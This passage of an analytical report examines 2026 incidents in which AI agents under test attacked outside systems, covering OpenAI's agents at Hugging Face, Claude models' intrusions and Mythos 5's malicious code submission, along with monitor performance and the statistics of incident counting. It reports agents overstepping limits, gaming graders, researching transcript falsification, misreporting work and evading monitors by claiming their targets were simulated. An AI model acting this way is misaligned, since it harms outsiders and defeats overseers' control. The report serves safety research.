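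In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents carried out the attack to look for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but it agrees that in many cases agents continued the attack days after finding the correct flag. The check they were trying to fool did not exist, so they gained nothing by continuing.

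The agents reached the internet partly through software flaws that neither OpenAI nor the supplier had known about. But OpenAI had also let many agents share a server that did not keep its users apart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had several warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network traffic to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests although the leaders of the response had not understood what the messages meant.

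Neither the tasks nor the server explains why the agents attacked another company. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly limited each agent to the specified weakness, and that agents realised the attack was out of scope. One agent quoted by OpenAI called it "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then added, "Yet goal solution." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. But the copy of the investigation posted on LessWrong, a discussion site, describes an agent that judged another's uploads malicious and did not take part.

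The 90 per cent figure describes agents that were already on a board devoted mostly to cheating. At most 6 per cent of the agents used that board, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Agents on the board also influenced each other. When one hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, another sent it the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. When it reviewed past training runs, it found that the research model had earned rewards by probing its surroundings and cheating. It also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised contact between agents had increased as training went on. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

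OpenAI's technical report describes the July attack as an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents happened to coincide. The scale of the attack was exceptional, but the report's own chronology makes the combination look less unusual. The tendency behind the attack had already appeared in fairly ordinary tasks, where nobody had asked the agents to hack anything. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't reach, and it tried to break through to the internet. Four days later, another agent lacked a protein database and left a note asking other agents to upload it.

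The case also complicates Bouke's formula, which assumes a fixed chance that the environment lets an out-of-scope action succeed. The agents at OpenAI raised that chance by persistently looking for gaps and telling each other what they had found. This is a good reason to accept the researchers' view, reported in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

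The evidence on what the agents did is strong, but the evidence on why they did it is less complete. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators could not run the research model, and its training was outside their remit. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, search the training data and ideally retrain a model without parts of that data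 to see whether the behaviour disappears.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the company's figures, which show that this happened in six of 141,006 runs and that four of the six affected the same organisation. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that the models accessed production data, uploaded malware publicly and compromised a company network. In *Deviant Machines*, a study that applies criminology to these events, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) report that 15 machines installed the malicious package. They count four incidents, including one that Anthropic's first search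 missed.

CyberScoop reports that two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that none had, but also that Anthropic had not yet reached one of the organisations, which may explain the difference.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, had left the machines online. The prompt, described earlier, wrongly said they were offline and set no limits on targets. In July, Anthropic therefore initially blamed mainly operational failures and the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. The intrusion would not have happened without those mistakes.

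The false prompt doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour, because they reacted differently to evidence that the systems were real. According to CyberScoop, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking live systems and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet but explained them away. It treated a system date in 2026 as proof of a simulation, although the year really was 2026. An unreleased internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. If the false prompt had been the whole cause, all three should have stopped when they saw through it. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the models were in different situations and the signs may have been clearer in some than in others, but it does show that a model could stop despite the same kind of mistake by its testers.

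Anthropic's September study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, attributes more of what happened to the models' behaviour than the July account does. It uses the terms "biased reasoning", which Lemieux and Abouzeid define as interpreting evidence selectively in a way that justifies continuing, and "recklessness", which they define as continuing despite likely harm. Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation falls under biased reasoning, and Opus 4.7's conduct looks more like recklessness. The two accounts are compatible, because a wrongly connected machine explains how Claude could reach strangers' systems and biased reasoning helps explain why it kept attacking them.

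If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, a correct prompt and a disconnected machine would be enough to fix the problem. If the model tends to believe whatever lets it finish its task, the same problem can arise wherever the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulation of the incident and reports that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often, though still at "concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true this time.

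### The UK institute's tests and the study of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given its test agents internet access. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that between 25 and 28 July these agents, which ran on Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, overstepped their task 19 times, in ten of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unconnected with the exercise and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. It also planted prompt injections to mislead other people's coding assistants. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that the outcome was harmless only because the maintainer refused the code.

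The institute's researchers then examined why Mythos 5 had done this. In *Alignment investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published in November, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the moment just before the model submitted the code. They summarised the transcript, as the original test had done, but replaced words such as "persona" that wrongly presented real people as simulated. They also added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it direct questions.

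With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack or preparations for it in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find those three runs worrying, because the model disregarded an explicit prohibition. The other 22 matter just as much for attribution, because they show that a clear prohibition stopped most of the attacks, when sixteen facts about the maintainer had stopped none. Better instructions might therefore have prevented the original incident. The testers had given the model a list of systems it must not touch, but no such list can name every stranger on the internet. A rule against attacking anything not explicitly permitted would at least have covered the maintainer.

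The study's main conclusion is that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that the wish to finish the task (or whatever plays that role in a model) influenced what it concluded from the evidence. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, 90 per cent of its answers cited the project's CLAUDE.md file, which contains instructions for a coding assistant, as a sign that the target was staged. Many human programmers keep such a file. In other answers, the model reasoned that the maintainer couldn't be an outsider because a proper exercise would never make a model attack one. This reasoning holds only if attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise.

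The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument like these, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them well. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although it had no new evidence.

A less damning explanation is that hacking exercises usually are simulated, and a model that reasonably assumes so will also tend to mistake real systems for simulated ones rather than the reverse. This fits the CLAUDE.md argument quite well, but it doesn't easily explain why Mythos 5 attacked in the same situations where, when asked, it said a real person would be hurt. However, the question itself may have prompted the model to think about harm, which it often didn't do while working. Across the models in the study, only 11 to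 57 per cent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Inattention may therefore explain some of what looks like motivated reasoning.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. This mismatch between their answers and their actions depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear only for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

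To see whether the behaviour occurred in more than one transcript, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
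| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low rates are hard to interpret. Newer Claude models suspected that they were in a test of alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. They may be better behaved, or better at recognising such tests. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is not entirely reassuring either, because the main reason it gave for not attacking was practical obstacles, rather than harm or scope. GPT-6 Astra's rate may be higher than it would be on the real internet, because in 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

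### Meta, Google and the Australian portals

Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents at Meta and Google as evidence that the problem isn't confined to one developer. Meta published a notice in August about a misconfigured third-party hacking test of its model Muse Spark 1.1. In September NBC News reported that Google had admitted one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Meta's notice attributes the incident to the test set-up, as Anthropic's did in July. Anthropic's later study is a reason to look beyond the set-up, because a misconfiguration can explain how a model reached an outside system without explaining what the model did once it had signs that the system was real.

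The cause of the Australian Medicare case, in which an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals, is still disputed. In a reconstruction by Wang and colleagues, models entered a restricted area using a saved sign-in, which is one way the access could have happened. The reconstruction can't establish whether the real agent also had a valid sign-in. If it did, whoever supplied the sign-in shares the responsibility, but if the agent had to find its own way in, the model's choice matters much more.

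In related cases, nobody had set a hacking task. Lemieux and Abouzeid report an independent laboratory's finding that, as early as March, agents with ordinary data-retrieval tasks probed public data providers for weaknesses when normal retrieval failed. As with the spreadsheet agent at OpenAI, being blocked on a task seems to have been enough to prompt this behaviour.

### Breaches that are also misaligned behaviour

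The best-documented cases differ most in how the model responded to signs that its target was real or out of scope.

| Case | Access | Task | Response to the signs | Misaligned behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Meant to be closed, with unknown flaws | Often unsolvable, but with clear limits | Recognised them and continued | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Online by mistake | False statement about the internet, no limits | Recognised them and continued | Yes |
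| Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | Online by mistake | False statement about the internet, no limits | Argued them away | Probably |
| Anthropic's internal model | Online by mistake | False statement about the internet, no limits | Stopped | Hardly |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the UK test | Online on purpose | Exclusion list that did not cover the maintainer | Called the maintainer simulated | Probably |

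All five are security incidents, because in each an agent attacked or entered a system whose owner had not agreed to it. This is true whatever the model believed, since a victim still has to replace its stolen passwords. In four of the five, the behaviour was also misaligned, or probably misaligned, because the agent went against its testers' evident intentions and no attacker directed it. No tester wanted an unrelated company or programmer attacked, even if the prompt did not rule it out.

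The US agencies' term "control incident" covers the Hugging Face attack fairly clearly. The agents took orders from each other, but those orders don't make the attack "instructed" under the definition, because an agent on a message board is neither the operator nor an adversary. Anthropic's cases are less clear, because the operator had told Claude to hack and had set no explicit limits. They qualify only if "stay inside the exercise" counts as an implicit limit, which the definition allows.

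The term "scheming" fits the deceptions by OpenAI's agents and Mythos 5 less well. Both were serious, but the London definition of scheming requires concealment from human oversight. OpenAI's agents researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful trials of this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic grader, not people. Mythos 5's fake accounts in the UK test deceived an outsider, not the people overseeing the model.

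### Why the tests give no rate for products

The UK institute found unsanctioned actions in 8 per cent of its runs, while Anthropic's July review found them in 0.004 per cent, a rate about 1,900 times lower. The two rates are not a fair comparison of Claude's behaviour, because the UK agents had open internet access, whereas most of Anthropic's were presumably offline and had no outsider to attack. Neither rate describes use by customers, who mostly don't ask an agent to break into things. The 60 per cent rate for Mythos 5 in the simulated exercises is even further from ordinary use, because the researchers designed those exercises to resemble a known failure.

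Testers also switch off protections that customers get, so that they can measure what a model can do before its release. At that stage, Anthropic said in a statement quoted in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, "we don't yet know what it is capable of". Preliminary results in OpenAI's technical report suggest that the standing instructions and software in its product can cut attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. In the runs OpenAI checked, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI was testing its own product, however, and readers can tell little about the remaining risk from a hundredfold reduction unless they know the starting rate.

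The tests are still relevant to products because Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have all been released. The agents' mistaken belief that they are in a simulation may also carry over to deployment. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of internal deployment traffic. That figure doesn't measure how often the belief led to harm, but an agent that mistakes a customer's live server for part of an exercise has less reason to be careful with it.

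## What a low number of sightings can show

Since tests give no failure rate for products, it is tempting to count public incidents instead, and a low count sounds reassuring. But an incident becomes public only if someone notices that something happened, works out that an agent did it and then tells outsiders. The expected number of public reports is therefore

true incidents × P(detected) × P(recognised) × P(disclosed)

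where each probability assumes that the step before it has happened. The invented figures below show what this does to two kinds of incident that are equally common.

| | Deleted databases | Copied customer lists |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone detects the event | 95% | 10% |
| They recognise an agent as the cause | 80% | 20% |
| They disclose it | 5% | 5% |
| Expected public reports | 38 | 1 |

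There are 38 times as many reports of agents deleting databases as of agents leaking customer lists, but this doesn't show that deletions are that much more common. Deletions are easier to notice because they stop the product working, whereas nothing visibly changes when someone copies a customer list or an agent weakens the tests that its program must pass.

Much smaller differences in how likely incidents are to be recorded can also mislead. Of the 72 cases of real-world harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, 32 involved lost data and ten involved disclosed data. If data loss is just over three times as likely as data disclosure to reach the catalogue, the two happen equally often.

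### How often users notice

The best evidence on users comes from a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 programmers completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions, but the programmers fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. When a failed check pointed to the problem, they readily identified it.

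Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, and people spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed half of the silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These were ordinary bugs planted in small tasks, so the percentages don't carry over to misaligned behaviour at work. An agent's unauthorised shortcut would probably be harder to spot than a bug, because the program may still work perfectly. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that agents often overstepped boundaries while appearing to complete the task, for example by creating files nobody had requested.

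Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done or claimed. About 90 per cent led only to lost effort and trust. Eleven, or roughly one for every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. Most incident counts lack a total from which to calculate such a rate. However, the figure of eleven is uncertain because the language model that graded severity matched human experts only 64 per cent of the time.

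The count also includes only episodes in which a developer objected, so it misses shortcuts that nobody noticed. The agent had misreported its own work in 23 per cent of the episodes, and that figure covers only the false reports that developers caught. Agents corrected the problem without being asked in only 3 per cent of the episodes with a visible resolution.

### What monitors miss

Software can read far more sessions than people can, but how much it catches varies widely by method. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared ways of detecting an agent's false claims of success on a benchmark of simulated customer service. With each method limited to flagging 5 per cent of sessions, a language model acting as judge caught 6 per cent of the false claims, hardly better than picking sessions at random. A small program trained for the task caught 51 per cent.

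*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested monitors on kinds of failure that differed from their training examples. A standard monitor caught 34 per cent of failures with false alarms on 0.5 per cent of harmless cases, and 44 per cent with false alarms on 2 per cent. That monitor was built on Gemma 2 9B, a small model by current standards, so a developer's own monitors may do better.

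Anthropic ran several of its monitors over the transcripts of the 2026 test breaches. One that reviews sessions afterwards flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack, but only about 1 per cent of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malware to PyPI. The monitor flagged so few because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the model's actions and their results, without its reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent of the actions. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, detected the behaviour reliably, but the company built them after the breaches and tested them on cases it already knew.

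An agent that convinces itself that an unauthorised action is justified may also convince the monitor. The chance of detection can therefore be lowest for the behaviour that alignment researchers most want to measure, which is a serious problem for any count based on monitoring.

### The incident that Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic had complete records of its tests and still overlooked a breach. It began searching on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and found three incidents within a day. It used AI agents to search the roughly 141,000 transcripts quickly, and the agents missed the runs that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while collecting transcripts for METR.

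An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a faulty set-up, and seven later attempts also failed. The model then broke into a stranger's machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information until it had used up its token allowance. Anthropic had the record in its files for about seven months.

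If four is the true total, the first search found 75 per cent of the incidents. With so few cases, a 95 per cent interval for the search's hit rate runs from about 30 to 95 per cent. These figures would be too high if the later, wider search also missed incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on such a scale. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, doubted that the company's own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic did find them in its own records, but OpenAI's announcement prompted the search.

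Outside organisations may also fail to notice an incident, or to recognise that an AI agent caused it. PyPI's security systems detected Mythos 5's malware and removed it after about an hour, but PyPI had no way to know that an AI agent in a safety test had published the package until Anthropic told it. Small deletions can also go unnoticed. Opus 4.7 deleted a user account at a real company, and the victims that Anthropic first reached had not detected the intrusions.

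### Slow and partial disclosure

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger held 59 incidents on 30 October 2026, all from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Of the disclosures, 24 per cent fully explained the root cause and 12 per cent named the exact model and version. Manifold benefits if customers think developers reveal too little, and its choice of what counts as full disclosure affects these percentages. The delay is easier to check because it depends mostly on dates.

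The 70-day figure is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out incidents that companies never disclose. The delay also makes recent months appear to have fewer incidents than they did. If half of all disclosures take longer than 70 days, a count at the end of October will include fewer than half of the September incidents that eventually become public. The missing root causes are a bigger obstacle for anyone comparing sources of harm, because without them a reader often can't tell whether an attacker, a misconfiguration or the agent's own choice was mainly responsible.

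Companies also disclose serious events first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* relays a Reuters report that six independent investigators had found ten websites besides the German wiki where OpenAI's agents left messages for each other. One belonged to a chemistry teacher. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing cases in order of their impact on outsiders and that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. That order is sensible for protecting victims but poor for measuring behaviour, because a harmless message on a teacher's website can reveal the same disregard for limits as a damaging one.

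### When a search finds nothing

Suppose somebody monitors *n* sessions and sees no incident. If every session has the same independent chance *x* of an incident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − x)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − x)^n = 0.05, so x ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 sessions without an incident, for example, the true rate is unlikely to exceed 1 per cent.

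The rule assumes that the monitor catches every incident. If it catches a share *s* of them, the bound rises to 3 / (s × n). The 1 per cent bound becomes 2.3 per cent if the monitor catches 44 per cent of incidents, and 17 per cent if it catches 6 per cent. If *s* is unknown, a clean record sets no firm limit on the incident rate.

For public reports, *s* is the product of the three probabilities in the opening formula. With the invented figures in the table, a year with no reports would be compatible with up to about 80 deleted databases or about 3,000 copied customer lists. A lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that a conspicuous kind of harm is rare, but very weak evidence about a hidden kind.

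OpenAI's internal monitoring found no conversation at the highest severity level in tens of millions of trajectories. For 20 million trajectories, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of one in 6.7 million. But if the monitor saw 75 per cent of the traffic and caught only one in 100 cases in which the agent had a persuasive excuse, the upper bound for those cases would be one in 50,000.

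The bound also applies only to sessions like the ones counted. If 10,000 sessions pass without an incident but only 100 of them last for days, the bound on the incident rate is 0.03 per cent for a session drawn at random from the same mix and 3 per cent for a long one. A company that then gives all its agents week-long tasks can rely only on the 3 per cent figure.

The rule also requires sessions to be independent, and they are not. Tang and colleagues found that misalignment had a 52 per cent chance of appearing in a session if the previous session in the same code repository contained some, compared with 34 per cent otherwise. Anthropic's four test breaches all occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. As an extreme case, suppose a tester runs ten tasks 100 times each and the task alone decides the outcome. The 1,000 runs then provide only as much information as ten observations.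 Even if no run showed the behaviour, the result would be consistent with a rate of about 26 per cent (3/n is too rough for so few observations).

### What ten runs in 122 describe

When a test does find incidents, a different formula gives the range. The UK AI Security Institute saw unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, a share *p* of 8.2 per cent. The Wilson interval, which Kumar and colleagues also use for the Agent Incident Registry, is

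[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 122 and z = 1.96, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. This interval applies to repeats of the institute's tests with the same mix of models and hacking tasks under the same relaxed conditions, and doesn't estimate how often a customer's agent oversteps.

The formula treats the runs as independent, so the interval is too narrow if some tasks provoke the behaviour much more than others. For comparison, the Registry has 336 records in which a generative agent acted. The Wilson interval for the share of these with realised harm is 20 to 29 per cent, but it widens to 15 to 38 per cent when Kumar and colleagues allow for records that come from the same source.

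### Reports that overstate

The opening formula leaves out false and mislabelled reports, which add to the public count. The count can include many such reports and still miss most real incidents. If 1,000 thefts produce one accurate report and nine mistaken ones, 90 per cent of the reports are wrong and 99.9 per cent of the thefts are unreported.

Automated searches produce many false alarms. Tang and colleagues used a language model that flagged 29,896 episodes of misalignment, and a second check rejected 46 per cent of them. In some of the rejected episodes, the model had flagged behaviour that the developer had not objected to. The rarer misaligned behaviour is, the larger the share of alerts that are false. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains misaligned behaviour, and a monitor catches 44 per cent of those sessions but also flags 2 per cent of the others. In a million sessions it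 would find 44 real cases and raise about 20,000 false alarms, so roughly one alert in 450 would be correct. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of such monitors, warns that too many false alarms can overwhelm the people who review them.

Broad definitions can inflate a count even when every label is correct. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that flagged 29 per cent of about 42,800 coding-agent trajectories from real use over five weeks. Its categories include ignored instructions and unrequested changes, but also endless loops and failed tool calls. OpenAI's monitor raised at most one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories. The first rate is at least 5,800 times the second, and most of that gap must come from what each system was designed to detect.

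Disclosure dates are a poor guide to when incidents happened. Anthropic's incidents happened from January onwards but became public between July and September, after OpenAI's announcement prompted other developers to check their records. A chart by disclosure date would therefore show a sudden rise in incidents in the summer.

It also encourages dramatic labels. CovertSwarm, a security company, complains of "breathless commentary" about a rogue AI at Hugging Face, although it thinks the facts supported a serious conclusion. Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel*, a law firm's note to company lawyers, stresses that the summer's breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute had different causes and that none occurred in ordinary commercial use. Manifold's ledger covers any harmful action the operator did not intend, so it could include an agent deleting the wrong folder by mistake.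 Readers may easily take such an accident for disobedience if it appears under a headline about "rogue" agents.

Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. For example, Anthropic at first blamed its breaches mainly on operational failures. It later wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

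## How security specialists and alignment researchers rank the risks

Because the counts are so incomplete, anyone deciding which agent risk to tackle first relies partly on judgement. Security specialists tend to prioritise harm that has already happened, while alignment researchers tend to prioritise what more capable agents might do. Some of the best-known people in both fields don't fit this description.

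### Official lists and individual estimates

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI presented its first report in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times, the panel described loss of control as a practical threshold, reached when people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bouke writes that the panel treated the largest of the year's incidents as an early warning and called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine. The panel doesn't rank loss of control against prompt injection or bad permissions in either account.

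*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment alongside system evaluations and secure evaluation infrastructure. But experts may want a subject studied because they know little about it, so a research priority isn't necessarily a large risk. OWASP's list of ten agent risks is sorted by type of failure, so it doesn't show whether attackers or agents that overstep their limits do more damage.

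The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, placed three incidents from the summer of 2026 at Level 2 of its severity scale for loss of control. In February, IST's *Q&A* (2026) defined loss of control as a model departing from its authorised limits so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the outcome. The attack on Hugging Face only partly met this definition, because Hugging Face shut the agents out after about two days.

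Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, Hindustan Times reports. A constant chance of about 1 per cent a year would add up to roughly 10 per cent over a decade. This is one researcher's estimate, not a ranking of risks. The quoted post doesn't separate the risk of agents acting on their own from the risk of people misusing AI.

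The other figure comes from Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, whom Platformer quotes as writing that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Globaia's *Already Happening* explains that she was comparing it with the reward hacking of six months earlier, in which agents gamed the measures used to score them. Her figure describes how close the attack felt to a takeover, not how likely a takeover is, so someone could accept it and still expect that a takeover will never happen.

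A survey could compare security specialists with alignment researchers only if it asked both groups the same question. It might ask what share of companies' losses from agents over the next two years will come from attackers, from misconfiguration and from agents that exceed their authority. "Which AI risk worries you most?" would be a poor question, because a security officer might think of risks to her company and an alignment researcher of risks to humanity.

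### The case for starting with observed harm

Accidents and loose permissions account for most of the known harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, which is the simplest reason to deal with them first. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at the Refugee Law Lab at York University, adds a political reason. "Catastrophic framing relocates regulation into the future tense," she told The Indian Express. A regulator preparing for superintelligence may neglect a company whose agent has just exposed its customers' data.

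The best argument against basing a budget on the public record is that known harm is a biased sample of all harm, so the budget will put too much money into conspicuous harms and none into a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

Another argument is that the remedies already exist. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, written before the incidents of 2026, compares agents to employees, who may also pursue their own goals at an employer's expense. Organisations have long used supervision to limit that risk, and the essay recommends giving agents routine tasks while people make strategic decisions. Experts quoted in The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine* take a similar view. One, Ramarao Kanneganti of Aganitha AI, distinguishes between giving an agent information and giving it authority.

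The experiments by Wang and colleagues support this argument, since no agent caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm important actions. But real users get tired of confirming. In the Understanding AI essay, Claude Code often asked permission for commands the writer didn't understand, and the writer soon gave it blanket permission for many of them. Grigorev was also running Claude Code without permission prompts when it destroyed his course platform.

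In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors predicted this problem on a larger scale. In a passage quoted by Understanding AI, they warned that companies, governments and armies might have to cut back on expensive human checks "or risk being outcompeted". The Understanding AI essay calls this a failure of imagination, but its own example suggests that the pressure is real even for one person working alone. Anyone who argues that least privilege and confirmation are sufficient has to assume that somebody will maintain them.

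Critics also object to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Eryk Salvaggio, a Cambridge University researcher cited by The Indian Express, argues that words such as "scheming" can imply intentions that the behaviour doesn't establish. Many of the user transcripts described earlier support his argument.

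Molnar accuses companies of "responsibility laundering". She says they describe a system as autonomous and hard to control when the harm is spectacular, but as a tool that somebody misused when the harm is mundane. Some companies' statements fit this pattern. Amazon blamed an engineer's access settings for the Kiro outage, while OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world. But Anthropic's don't, because it first blamed its spectacular breaches mainly on operational failures and only later put more weight on the models' reasoning.

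Whether an operator was at fault is also a separate question from what its agent did. Lemieux and Abouzeid call the agents "deviant", meaning that they departed from a rule, and use verbs such as "believed" only to report what an agent wrote. They divide the duty to prevent such events among developers, testing partners, operators and platforms. An investigator can therefore report that an agent recognised a limit and ignored it without excusing the company that ran the agent.

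In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offer what they call a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. According to The Indian Express, they would hold companies responsible for harm their agents cause unintentionally, including during internal tests. They argue that liability for ignoring basic safety rules would encourage companies to invest in control.

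### The case for severity and trend

Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, asks how people can keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. In November 2026 he said that significant losses of control were already happening in cyberspace and could easily happen in financial markets, Hindustan Times reports. He also said that the agents had taken control of "a large part of OpenAI". That goes further than the company's report, which describes administrator access to one research cluster. His main argument is about what more capable systems will be able to do, so it doesn't depend on the size of that intrusion.

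There is some evidence that agents are becoming harder to contain. METR wrote in May that robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Cotra was already worried, but she found the attack far more severe than she had expected, both in the agents' motives and in what they achieved, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The attack is a reason to revise any forecast that had ruled it out, though one event doesn't establish a trend.

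The number of agents matters too. In Bouke's model, if each of N agents has the same independent chance F of overstepping before it finishes or runs out of attempts, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − F)^N

If F is 0.01 per cent, one agent is very unlikely to overstep, but a developer that runs 20,000 of them has an 86 per cent chance that at least one will. Bouke cautions that agents in a shared environment may not be independent. OpenAI's agents clearly weren't, because one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

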